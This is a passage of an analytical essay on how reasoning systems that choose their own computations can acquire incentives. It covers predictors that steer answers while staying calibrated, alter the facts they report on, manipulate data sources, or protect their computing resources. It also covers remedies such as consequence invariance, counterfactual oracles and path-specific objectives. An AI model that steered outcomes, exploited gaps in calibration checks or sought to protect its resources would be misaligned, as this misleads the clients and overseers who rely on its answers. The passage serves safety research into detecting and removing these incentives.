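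Offering to change the fact can distinguish the two reasoners, but only after they have answered. Before then, both would welcome an easy way to settle the fact in either direction, because they would then know it. If someone offers to reverse the fact after the answer has been given, the belief-directed reasoner would be indifferent, because it would be just as sure of the opposite. The answer-directed reasoner would give something up to prevent the reversal. A reasoner that wanted the company to have made a profit would care about the direction of the change, whatever it had answered.

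Suppose a drug makes the reasoner 99 per cent sure of "yes" whatever the truth is, and taking it reduces the reward by as much as one computation does. The belief-directed reasoner expects a reward of −0.106 from the drug and −0.322 from computing, so it takes the drug. A reasoner that receives a logarithmic score from a client expects −2.36 from the drug, because half the time it would confidently give the wrong answer, so it refuses. The two rewards were equivalent only because the reasoner's beliefs came from evidence by Bayes' rule.

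The drug experiment is the most revealing of these, since it also separates curiosity from payment by the logarithmic score. It matters for how people formalize these problems. Callaway and colleagues reward a reasoner on stopping with the payoff it expects, not the one it gets, and note that the expected payoff has lower variance. This helps when training a policy, but taken literally, the reward could be earned through false confidence. A policy that can only run honest computations can't gain reward this way, so its behaviour can't reveal which of the two rewards it would pursue if they differed.

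### Whether caring about accuracy is caring about the world

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine instead, the shopper should change what is in the basket, while the detective should change his list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief ought to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world fits it.

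On one view, a reasoner that cares about accuracy is like the detective and has no goal for the world. It adjusts its belief until it probably matches the accounts, whatever they contain. Satsangi and colleagues say that their surveillance agent has no preference for one state over another, so long as it knows which one it is in. Its reward can therefore rank policies for gathering evidence without ranking the states that the evidence is about.

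The opposing view is that accuracy is a relation between a belief and a fact, so nobody can want it without wanting something that depends on the fact. The reasoner that refuses the drug gives up a pleasant state of mind because of facts outside its mind. The detective, too, wants his list to match the basket, and he could satisfy that same desire by writing carefully or by slipping butter into the basket. He adjusts only the list because he has no access to the basket, or has some further scruple about changing what is in it.

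Both views are right about the hidden-fact example, because they concern different properties of the goal. The first is right that the goal is indifferent between "yes" and "no", and the second is right that an account based only on belief doesn't explain why the reasoner would refuse the drug.

The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio drew a related distinction in 1994 after studying people playing Tetris. Players often rotated a falling piece more than they needed to, because turning it on the screen was quicker than imagining it turned. Kirsh and Maglio called such moves epistemic actions, because they make the player's thinking easier, and contrasted them with pragmatic actions, which bring the player physically closer to the goal. Every computation in the hidden-fact example is an epistemic action, but it may still serve a goal about the world, just as the Tetris players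 rotated their pieces in order to win.

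## Testing for a preference between outcomes

A reasoner that only wants to know whether the company made a profit doesn't care which answer is true, and neither does one that wants to answer correctly. Fornasiere and colleagues treat a preference between outcomes as the mark of a goal, because a goal-directed agent breaks the symmetry between two outcomes by preferring one. They add that having a goal requires a choice between that goal and plausible alternatives, such as its opposite.

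Their classifier with double weight on one class shows how such a preference can appear in behaviour. Suppose the classifier sees many cases that look alike, and a fraction p of them are "yes". Its best output is p if every case counts equally in training, but 2p/(1 + p) if the "yes" cases count double. With the double weight, it therefore outputs 67 per cent for cases that are evenly split, and anyone who compares its outputs with the true frequencies will notice the bias. A stopping rule can only change in whole steps, though, so a similar bias may not change it at all.

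### Relabelling the future

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea of symmetry as a condition called consequence invariance. The condition applies to a predictor Q, which takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability Q(y | x).

The definition starts from all the complete histories that the world might have, with a prior probability distribution over them. It then divides the variables in those histories into past and future. The past contains everything in the training data and everything that could have caused any of that data. The future contains the rest, including the predictions that the system will release. A permitted relabelling σ matches each history one-to-one with a history (possibly itself), under two conditions:

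- The two histories have the same past.
- Every set of histories has the same prior probability as the set that σ turns it into.

A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every permitted relabelling and every question it can take,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

where σx and σy are the context and the statement rewritten to describe the relabelled histories.

For example, suppose a fair coin tossed next week will decide which of two otherwise similar towns hosts a festival. One relabelling swaps heads and tails, along with everything that follows from them in each town. The predictor must then give the same answer to each question about a festival in one town as it gives to the matching question about the other. Bengio and colleagues stress that a relabelling usually has to change many variables, because it must preserve the logic of the whole world.

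The paper's assumptions guarantee three kinds of relabelling. The first shuffles the random noise that acts after the system releases its predictions. The second flips any chosen set of future coin tosses. The third swaps self-fulfilling predictions that have equal prior probability.

In one example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time. Its chance of moving right equals the probability that the predictor announced for that step, as long as this is between 1/4 and 3/4. The predictor could therefore influence where the marker goes while making only accurate announcements. Exchanging left and right is a permitted relabelling here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces 0.7 for a step to the right at position 3 must announce 0.3 for a step to the right at position −3. It therefore can't drive the marker to position 5 from both 3 and −3, because it would have to make a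 step to the right the likelier one at both positions. It could still drive the marker to 0, because exchanging left and right leaves 0 where it is.

An ideal Bayesian predictor always satisfies consequence invariance. Its prediction is the prior probability of x, y and the data together, divided by the prior probability of x and the data. A relabelling preserves prior probabilities and leaves the data unchanged, so the ratio stays the same. A predictor that always predicts 0.5 also satisfies consequence invariance, so the condition doesn't imply accuracy.

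The condition guarantees neutrality only between outcomes that are equally likely under the prior. If rain tomorrow has a probability of 0.7, no permitted relabelling turns "rain" into "no rain", and if the past already determines tomorrow's weather, no relabelling changes it. Bengio and colleagues describe the condition as a specification rather than a practical test, because one must find a suitable symmetry before one can show that a predictor violates it.

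### Swapping "yes" and "no"

Consequence invariance doesn't apply directly to the hidden-fact example. The company's profit or loss last quarter is already settled and has probably influenced some of the available data. If so, it belongs to the past, which no permitted relabelling changes. The condition also concerns how a predictor answers given questions, whereas a computation-selection policy decides which evidence to gather.

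An analogous test exchanges "yes" and "no" in the fact, in every result and in the answer. The prior is even and the results are equally reliable for both values, so the swap doesn't change the probability of any possible run. A policy passes if it treats the two answers symmetrically, stopping at a given lead for "no" exactly when it would stop at the same lead for "yes".

The optimal policy passes the test when both correct answers earn a reward of 1, because it stops at a lead of two whichever answer is ahead. When the prior favours "yes", the best policy may treat the two answers differently, as it does with a prior of 0.8. This doesn't show a preference, because the swap would then change the probabilities too and no longer be a fair test.

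The formal approach also helps settle whether wanting a correct answer counts as preferring one outcome to another, which the informal definition leaves open. Swapping "yes" and "no" in the fact, the results and the answer leaves every right answer right. Exchanging right answers with wrong ones would require swapping only the fact. The test excludes that swap because it changes the probabilities, making the results wrong 80 per cent of the time. By this standard, a policy can pursue correctness without preferring one outcome to another.

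Suppose a correct "yes" is worth 2 and a correct "no" is still worth 1. Stopping at a lead of two either way has a net value of 1.265, compared with 1.262 for waiting for a lead of three before answering "no". The best rule therefore stays the same and passes the swap test. But the reasoner's average net value is now 1.735 when the fact is "yes" and 0.794 when it is "no", so passing the test doesn't prove that the reasoner is indifferent to which fact is true.

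An experimenter could reveal the difference by lowering the penalty for each computation from 0.05 to 0.04. The best rule would then be to wait for a lead of three before answering "no", whereas a reasoner with equal payoffs would still stop at two.

If a correct "yes" is worth 4, the policy fails the test even at the original price. When "no" leads by two, there is still a 1 in 17 chance that the fact is "yes", and the larger reward makes it worth checking further. The best rule is now to answer "yes" when it leads by two and "no" when it leads by three. This rule has a net value of 2.247, compared with 2.206 for the symmetrical rule, and it answers "yes" 52.3 per cent of the time. It becomes better than the symmetrical rule when a correct "yes" is worth more than about 2.12.

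Failing the test doesn't show what the reasoner hopes for, either. Subtracting 4 from every payoff when the fact is "yes" and 1 when it is "no" lowers every policy's average payoff by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. The payoff is then 0 for a right answer, −4 for missing a "yes", and −1 for wrongly answering "yes". A doctor might have these payoffs if they consider a missed illness four times as bad as a false alarm. The doctor demands more evidence before declaring a patient healthy, but may still strongly hope that the patient is healthy.

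### Steering the answer with honest beliefs

A reasoner can also prefer to give one answer over another. For example, a forecaster might prefer to answer "profit" but never misreport the evidence. It stops computing as soon as "profit" leads by one and otherwise continues.

If the fact is "yes", then "yes" eventually gets ahead in the results. If the fact is "no", let r be the probability that "yes" ever gets ahead by one. This happens immediately with probability 0.2. Otherwise "yes" falls one behind and must gain one twice to get ahead, which has probability r². So r = 0.2 + 0.8r², and the relevant solution is r = 1/4. Across both values of the fact, the forecaster answers "yes" with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5 per cent.

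In the other 37.5 per cent of cases the forecaster never stops. A practical version must eventually stop and answer "no", but this reduces the forecaster's influence only slightly.

| Answers "yes" at a lead of | Answers "no" at a lead of | Share of "yes" answers | Right answers | Average computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50.0% | 94.1% | 2.94 |
| 1 | 2 | 59.5% | 85.7% | 1.79 |
| 1 | 3 | 61.8% | 87.1% | 2.47 |
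| 1 | 4 | 62.3% | 87.4% | 3.12 |

The forecaster's beliefs are calibrated under all these rules, so the bias lies entirely in the decision to accept weaker evidence for "yes" than for "no".

It also loses little value. The rule in the second row of the table has a net value of 0.768, only 0.026 below the optimum. A private bonus of about 0.28 for each "yes" would offset the loss.

MEG, which measures how much better a hypothesised goal predicts a policy than random choice does, detects this bias. With at most three computations, the forecaster answers "yes" if the first result is "yes", or if the first is "no" and the next two are both "yes". The probability of a "yes" answer is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32 × 0.5, or 58 per cent.

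| Policy | Share of "yes" answers | Right answers | MEG for a correct answer | MEG for which answer it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three | 50% | 89.6% | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Stop as soon as "yes" leads | 58% | 84.8% | 1.00 bits | 2 bits |

The 2 bits come from the first two decisions. A reasoner that wanted to answer "yes" would always compute at the start. After one result, it would stop if that result was "yes" and continue if it was "no". At the third decision, the choice no longer affects the chance of a "yes". If the results are tied, for example, stopping leaves the answer to a coin toss, and another computation is equally likely to favour either side.

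### Why 62.5 per cent is the limit

The limit follows from the general rule that, for honest beliefs, the average belief after seeing evidence equals the belief before it. For example, if a computation moves a belief from 50 per cent to either 80 or 20 per cent with equal probability, the average is still 50 per cent. This also holds for any sequence of computations and any stopping rule that has to stop eventually.

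Let q be the probability that the forecaster ends by answering "yes" at 80 per cent, and let L be the average belief in the remaining cases. Then

0.8q + L(1 − q) = 0.5

L can't be negative, so 0.8q is at most 0.5 and q is at most 0.625. To get close to this limit, the forecaster has to make L almost zero by answering "no" only when nearly certain. In general, the share of "yes" answers can't exceed the prior divided by the confidence that a "yes" requires. If "yes" required a lead of two, the limit would be 0.5 ÷ (16/17), or 53.1 per cent. The reasoner that earned 4 for a correct "yes" was close to this, at 52.3 per cent.

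Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces it with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to decide correctly, initially puts the probability of guilt at 30 per cent, and convicts if it reaches 50 per cent. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but must by law report the result fully and honestly.

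An investigation that always reveals the truth leads to conviction 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3 in 7 innocent ones. It points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and half of the defendants it points to are guilty. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, despite knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty and why the prosecutor chose this investigation. The rule about average belief gives the same figure, 0.3 ÷ 0.5. The judge is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as if every defendant went free without an investigation.

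Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayesian reasoning imposes only one restriction, the rule about averages. For any set of final beliefs that averages to the prior, some investigation produces that set. The forecaster has less freedom than the prosecutor, because the available computations move the belief in fixed steps and the forecaster chooses only when to stop.

Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, study this narrower kind of control. Their main example is a committee chairman who wants a particular candidate hired and decides when to end the discussion and call a vote. Everyone hears the same evidence at the same time, so the chairman has no private information. If the discussion ends when the shared belief reaches either an upper level H or a lower level L, the probability of reaching H first from a starting belief p is

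(p − L) ÷ (H − L)

With p = 0.5, H = 0.8 and L close to 0, this is again 62.5 per cent. They also derive the probability of reaching H when the candidate is unsuitable, which is 1/4 with these numbers, as found above. The committee can't infer anything bad from the chairman's decision to stop, because the chairman isn't hiding any evidence.

For fixed values of H and L, Brocas and Carrillo find that the reliability of each piece of evidence affects only how quickly the discussion ends. In the hidden-fact example, reliability also determines how confident the reasoner is at a lead of one, so weaker evidence can let a biased forecaster answer "yes" more often. If each computation were right 60 per cent of the time, the forecaster could stop at a belief of 60 per cent and answer "yes" in up to 83 per cent of cases. With computations that are right 90 per cent of the time, the limit falls to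 56 per cent.

### Whether anyone would be misled

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether such a stopping rule is misleading. In a discussion in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), Peter Armitage accepted that posterior probabilities don't depend on the stopping rule, but he counted this against Bayesian methods. He said people would be misled if they didn't know that an investigator had deliberately stopped once the data had moved far enough from a hypothesis.

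Hendriksen and colleagues give a short proof of the fact both sides accept. Once we know all the results, we also know that the rule stopped there, so learning about the rule adds no information. In simulations described in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017), Rouder sampled until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or until 25 samples, and the stated odds were still calibrated, matching the actual frequencies.

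A client who sees the results, or is told the correct probability of 80 per cent, is therefore not misled about the company. But a client who sees only the word "yes", and assumes that the forecaster waits for a lead of two, will think that answer is 94 per cent reliable when it is only 80 per cent reliable. Armitage's warning is right about this client, and about one who sees "profit" in 62.5 per cent of reports and concludes that most companies are profitable.

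Measuring the forecaster's error rate separately for each value of the fact would reveal steering. The accurate rule gives a wrong answer 1 time in 17 for both values. The steering rule with no limit on computing wrongly answers "yes" in a quarter of the cases where the fact is "no", and never answers "no" when the fact is "yes". A calibration check alone would not detect this difference, because it groups cases by stated probability rather than by the fact's true value.

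*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) analyses an expert who faces such a check repeatedly. The client compares each stated probability with the observed frequencies, acts on the forecasts as long as they match, and otherwise ignores them. The paper proves that, if being ignored is bad enough for the expert, the best the expert can do in the long run is exactly what a sender could achieve by Bayesian persuasion. The expert can merge truthful forecasts into vaguer ones and still pass the check, provided the averages remain right.

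In their example, the weather stays the same from one day to the next 80 per cent of the time, so the truthful forecast for rain is either 80 or 20 per cent. Suppose the client buys an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 60 per cent. An honest expert makes a sale on half of all days. An expert who announces 60 per cent on every "80 per cent" day and on half of the "20 per cent" days makes a sale on three quarters of all days, and it rains on 60 per cent of those days. The calibration check doesn't catch this expert, who blurs information they already have, or the forecaster who stops early and never acquires it.

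### What honest beliefs guarantee

If beliefs are calibrated, a client can trust each stated probability, and no choice of computations can move the average of those probabilities away from the prior. If the prior is 50 per cent, an investor who puts 80 pounds into the company at 80 per cent, 20 pounds at 20 per cent, and so on in proportion will invest 50 pounds on average whatever the forecaster does. Similarly, Brocas and Carrillo point out that a chairman gains nothing by controlling a committee's discussion when the chance of hiring rises linearly with the candidate's apparent quality. Steering works when the response jumps at a threshold, as it does when the reasoner has to answer "yes" or "no".

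Honest beliefs guarantee much less about which computations the reasoner runs. A reasoner with honest beliefs can still stop early when it leans toward one answer, be right less often, and strongly prefer giving one answer over another.

Giving the client access to further evidence limits the damage. Brocas and Carrillo show that the chairman's influence shrinks as evidence becomes cheaper for the other members, and disappears when evidence is free. In the hidden-fact example, a client who can buy computations at 0.05 each would buy more whenever the forecaster stopped at a lead of one. The client would then accept a "yes" only at a lead of two, so the limit would fall from 62.5 to 53.1 per cent. If each computation cost more than about 0.073, the client would accept the forecaster's answer.

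Fornasiere and colleagues propose a system in which a generator produces lines of reasoning and an estimator assigns probabilities. They hold that only the estimator must be neutral, because it can evaluate misleading or self-serving arguments fairly. The steering forecaster shows that a neutral estimator isn't enough if a biased generator also controls how much evidence the estimator receives before someone acts on its answer. The forecaster's estimator is perfectly neutral, in the sense that every probability follows from the results by Bayes' rule, but the choice of when to stop still favours "yes". Bengio and colleagues apply their requirements to the whole prediction, including any reasoning steps the system chose along the way, so a bias in that choice would count as a fault in the prediction. But a test that gave the estimator a fixed set of results and checked its probabilities would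 not find the bias.

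## When a computation can change the world

The forecaster who stops as soon as "profit" leads can change what a client hears, but not whether the company made a profit. The causal diagram of the hidden-fact example has no arrow from the policy to the fact, and several verdicts depend on its absence. In practice, a reasoner may run experiments, call software tools, spend hours on a question and publish its answer, and any of these can let the policy affect the fact.

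### An action that sets the fact

Suppose the reasoner can also take an action that makes the fact "yes" with probability 0.99, whatever it was before. After taking it, the reasoner should answer "yes" without computing further, because certainty would add only 0.01. If the action reduces the reward by k, its net value is 0.99 − k. Computing in the usual way is worth 0.794, so a policy that earns 1 for a correct answer takes the action whenever k is below about 0.196.

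If the client instead compares the answer with the fact as it was before the action, a reasoner that takes the action and says "yes" is right only half the time, because the action gives no evidence about that earlier fact. The policy therefore never takes the action and goes back to computing until one answer leads by two. Both clients pay for "a correct answer", and the reasoner behaves the same way for either one unless it can change the fact.

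The table gives the results of the earlier tests when the client pays for matching the later fact and the action costs 0.10.

| Test | Without the action | With the action |
|---|---|---|
| Control incentive on the fact | No | Yes |
| Intends the fact to be "yes" | No | Yes |
| MEG for the fact | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Terminal arrow from the fact's mechanism | No | No |
| Preference for "yes" over "no" | No | No |

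The policy now earns 0.89. It would earn 0.40 if it still took the action, with its penalty, and said "yes", but the action didn't change the fact. The policy therefore has a control incentive on the fact. To test for intention, the natural comparison is a reasoner that says "yes" at once and earns 0.5. If the altered fact were guaranteed, that reasoner would earn 0.99, which is more than the policy's 0.89. The policy therefore intends to alter the fact under the definition that Ward and colleagues use, which was impossible before the new arrow was added. MEG rises to 1 bit because a desire for "yes" perfectly predicts one choice between two options.

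The last two rows don't change. If the fact affected neither the payoff nor the results, the policy would not spend anything to alter it, so "yes" is only a means. If a second action set the fact to "no" at a cost of 0.09, the policy would switch to it to save 0.01. The policy has no preference for either answer in itself, but falsifying a company's accounts would still harm the company.

### Queries that disturb, and time that passes

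Few computations determine a fact directly, but many affect what they measure. Suppose the forecaster asks the company's finance department for an early figure, which is right 80 per cent of the time. In half the cases where the figure is wrong, the department adjusts the accounts to match it. The figure then agrees with the final accounts 90 per cent of the time, so one query with a penalty of 0.05 has a net value of 0.85. No strategy that leaves the accounts alone has a net value above 0.794. If both kinds of query carry the same penalty, a policy rewarded for matching the final accounts will choose the one that affects them.

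This also adds an arrow from the policy to the fact, and so a control incentive, but the other tests give different results. The query turns as many profits into losses as losses into profits, so half of all companies still report a profit. The policy passes the swap test and MEG for the fact stays at zero, so checking only for a preferred outcome would miss the interference.

Other queries change only the evidence. For example, a leading question can alter what a witness says about last year, but not what happened. Here the new arrow runs from the policy to the results, so the policy gains a control incentive on them. This is usually harmless for a reasoner that wants correct answers, because it has reason to phrase its questions so that the replies are reliable.

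Time can add an arrow even when the reasoner does nothing else to affect the world. Suppose the question is whether a share price has passed some mark by the time the reasoner answers. Each computation takes an hour and gives no information about the price, and in each hour a "no" has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a permanent "yes". Answering at once is worth 0.5. The best policy is to run four useless computations and then say "yes", which is right 79.5 per cent of the time and has a net value of 0.595, so the computing is not a sign of curiosity. The client can remove this arrow by asking about the price at a fixed time.

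### Answers that make themselves true

If publishing the answer affects the fact, the diagram gains an arrow from the answer to the fact. Suppose publishing either answer makes it true with probability 0.99. The reasoner should pick one immediately, for an expected reward of 0.99, because there is nothing worth finding out first.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies milder cases, in which a forecast changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes two things a forecaster might aim for. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have a lower loss in the world that the first one produces. It is performatively optimal if its loss in the world it produces is at least as low as the loss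 any other forecast would have in the world that other forecast would produce.

One version of their coin example shows the difference. Let the chance of heads be 0.7 + 0.2 × (q − 0.5), where q is the forecast. The stable forecast is 75 per cent, because the chance of heads is then exactly 75 per cent. But a forecast of 83.3 per cent has a lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188. It raises the chance of heads to 76.7 per cent, which makes the coin more predictable and reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call these two ways of predicting well "learning" and "steering".

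Proper scoring rules, which make honesty the best policy when forecasts have no effect, don't prevent steering. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that under fairly mild assumptions the highest-scoring forecast almost never matches the forecaster's real belief. In one of their examples, a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money accordingly. If the paper announces probability p, the real probability becomes

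p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts, 10, 60 and 90 per cent, each produce a run with the probability they state. Under the quadratic score, a common proper rule, they score 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82 on average, so a forecaster choosing among them would be indifferent between 10 and 90 per cent. But the best forecast overall is 100 per cent, which causes a run 94.6 per cent of the time and scores 0.892 on average. The best reassuring forecast, about 3 per cent, scores 0.844. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would therefore choose a forecast that makes a run very likely, even if it had no interest in banks.

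For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues design scores that make the best forecast as close to honest as one likes, provided the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. They prove this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier found a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation in a model with audits.

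A forecaster can instead learn from each round without accounting for its own influence. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining on the latest data converges to a stable forecast if the loss is suitably curved and the world doesn't react too strongly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to any online learner whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

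Such a learner doesn't steer, but it can still reach a bad outcome. In the bank example, a forecaster could always announce the frequency that its last forecast produced. Its forecasts would then drift to 10 per cent if they started below 60 per cent and to 90 per cent if they started above it, so the starting point would determine whether the bank was likely to fail. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable forecasts converge to the one with the highest loss.

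### Thinking and acting by turns

In the hidden-fact example, the reasoner thinks, answers and stops. More often, thinking and acting alternate, and each action determines what there is to think about next. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) models this as a meta Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or meta-BAMDP. Its state consists of the state of the environment, the reasoner's beliefs about how the environment works, and a "planning-belief" that records how far the reasoner has planned. A physical action can change all three, while a computation changes only the planning-belief and carries a constant penalty. The planning carries over after the reasoner acts.

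They apply this to slot machines with unknown odds. Suppose two pulls remain, one machine has paid out five times in nine, and the other is untried. Starting from a belief that all odds are equally likely, the reasoner gives the familiar machine a 54.5 per cent chance of paying and the untried one 50 per cent, so without planning it pulls the familiar machine. Planning one step ahead shows that a win on the untried machine would make it the better choice for the last pull. Trying it first therefore gives 1.106 expected wins over the two pulls, against 1.091 for starting with the familiar one. The planning step is worthwhile if the penalty for computing is less than about 0.015 expected wins, and it changes which machine the reasoner pulls and what it then learns.

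The diagram now has a path from the policy through the belief and the act to the next situation, and from there to later payoffs. A control incentive on the outside world is therefore possible, even though each computation directly changes only the plan. In this model the reasoner always takes the act that its current plan rates highest, so whoever chooses the computations has some control over the acts.

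Godara and Alemán prove that in these slot-machine problems the optimal policy computes only when computing will change its next action. It doesn't plan now for later use, because most possible futures never arise and it can plan for the others when they do. This result depends on computations staying available with the same penalty. Their model also counts time only in physical actions, so thinking never delays an action. They note that including thinking time would require a semi-Markov model.

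Beliefs that carry over can also mislead an observer. If a client will ask about the same hidden fact three times, the reasoner should compute until one answer leads by three before it first replies, just as it should if the client asked only once and a right answer earned a reward of 3. An observer who knew only about the first question would see the reasoner gather more evidence than that question justified, and might conclude that it was curious.

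### Reasons to protect resources

Suppose ten questions remain and there is a 5 per cent chance that the reasoner will lose its computer for all of them. Each question is worth 0.794 with computing and 0.5 without it, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 × 0.294, or 0.147. A policy that maximises its total payoff would give up as much as 0.147 to remove the risk, which is about what it gives up to compute for one question. The new arrows from the policy to the computer and from the computer to later payoffs create a control incentive on the computer. The mechanism test would still show that the policy values the computer only as a means.

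Under the same policy, the reasoner has a reason to prefer easy questions. A question that starts with a 95 per cent probability of "yes" is worth 0.95, so a reasoner that can influence which questions arrive should accept a loss of up to 0.156 to replace an ordinary question with an easy one.

These reasons disappear if the reward covers only the current question. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, require this of one of their designs, an AI that can only pick from a short list of safe answers. If its reward covered several questions, they warn, it could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Short-sightedness can be difficult to guarantee, though, because training can reward foresight even when the stated objective does not.

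### Experiments with hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learning systems exploit their influence on their own future data when they are supposed to ignore it. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one removes the randomness from the other in the next round, which makes it easy to predict.

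The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The objective counts only the current reward, so the agent should always defect.

The ordinary learning algorithms that Krueger and colleagues used as a baseline passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They kept the same measure of performance, but with large populations the learners often failed, sacrificing accuracy or reward in the current round to make the next one easier.

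The failures may arise because selection works over a longer period than the learners do, but they also occurred when selection followed every round. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have a high reward at the moment of selection. Even without a population, a similar correlation skewed the estimates of Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of each action. In three of five runs, the supposedly short-sighted agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

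A remedy called context swapping moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits another. It reduced the failures nearly to the baseline level, but cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some cases with ten learners and selection after every round.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose readers become more interested in whatever topics it shows them, and return more often when they like the articles. Population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers more. Among systems with over 60 per cent accuracy, it caused more change even when accuracy was the same. Context swapping didn't work well in this simulation.

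These are small simulations, and the researchers built the opportunity for influence into each one. They still show that a designer can't determine a system's incentives from its reward alone. The same could happen with computation-selection policies. If a developer kept whichever policies scored best over many questions, the developer would keep those that disturbed the accounts or attracted easy questions, even if each policy's reward covered one question at a time.

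### Scoring against a world without the answer

A client who compares the answer with the earlier fact removes the incentive to change that fact. Questions about the future have no earlier fact, so Armstrong and O'Rourke use a counterfactual one. Their counterfactual oracle usually shuts down without a reward before people read its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule. The oracle receives a reward only in these "erasures", so its best answer is its honest forecast for a world in which nobody reads that answer.

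They trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. This training gave the network no incentive to steer profits, but its error fell to zero only when its predictions stayed hidden. For example, it learned to predict 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, and the company made 7.8 when people read the prediction. A prediction of 10.5 would have stayed correct after people read it.

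The design has other weak points. The automatic grader must be impossible to manipulate, and nobody can ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, or the first oracle will start to predict the effects of the second one's answer. An oracle can predict whether a treatment works only if someone tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model. This makes real erasures unnecessary, but the forecast then depends on how well the model represents a world without the answer.

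Erasure has a more basic gap for a reasoner that chooses its own computations, because it hides the answer only after the queries have gone out. The forecaster whose question leads the finance department to adjust its accounts would still earn 0.85 when nobody reads the forecast. The client has to compare the answer with a copy of the accounts from before the first query, and the reasoner must not be able to alter that copy. If the only record is the one the reasoner's action rewrites, the action is again worth 0.99 − k.

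### Leaving one path out of the reward

A designer can also leave the influence in place but stop rewarding it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this for what they call delicate parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. They give the agent the reward its action would have brought if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action.

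In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. The path-specific agent computes its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short way.

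In the hidden-fact example, with the fact as the delicate part, this objective scores outcomes as if the fact were "yes" half the time, even after the fact-altering action. Taking the action and saying "yes" is then worth only 0.5 − k, so the policy goes back to computing, and the control incentive on the fact disappears.

The influence may remain even when the policy has no incentive to exert it. Suppose the query that disturbs the accounts costs 0.04 and a harmless one costs 0.05. The path-specific objective treats both as right 80 per cent of the time, so the policy picks the one with the lower cost. The first query alone then changes the accounts one time in ten. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, and they say that stability is hard to prove.

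In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, the method slowed the drift in readers' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Some drift remained, though even random recommendations caused some. Context swapping looked effective at first but led to more drift in the end. The method also needs a good simulation or strong assumptions, because beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't establish what would have happened along the permitted paths.

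### Asking what each published answer would cause

Bengio and colleagues deal with influence by treating a published prediction as an intervention. Their predictor learns to estimate what the probability would be if the system published q, and no training signal rewards it for the effects of publication. A separate program then searches for a q that matches the probability the predictor gives if q is published.

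There may be several such numbers, and choosing between them means choosing between outcomes. Bengio and colleagues give this choice to the outer program, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. For the bank, that criterion selects 10 per cent. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the choice could instead be made without regard to consequences, for example by picking the least committal prediction about the future. If that means the forecast closest to even odds, it selects 60 per cent, which makes a run six times as likely as under the first criterion. Whoever writes the criterion therefore needs a preference between these outcomes, even though the predictor may have none.

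Fornasiere and colleagues also say that answering these "if you were to output q" questions accurately remains an open problem. The system publishes only one value each time, so nobody observes what effects the other values would have had. If the reasoner chooses its own computations, someone has to ask the same question about each query before the reasoner sends it.

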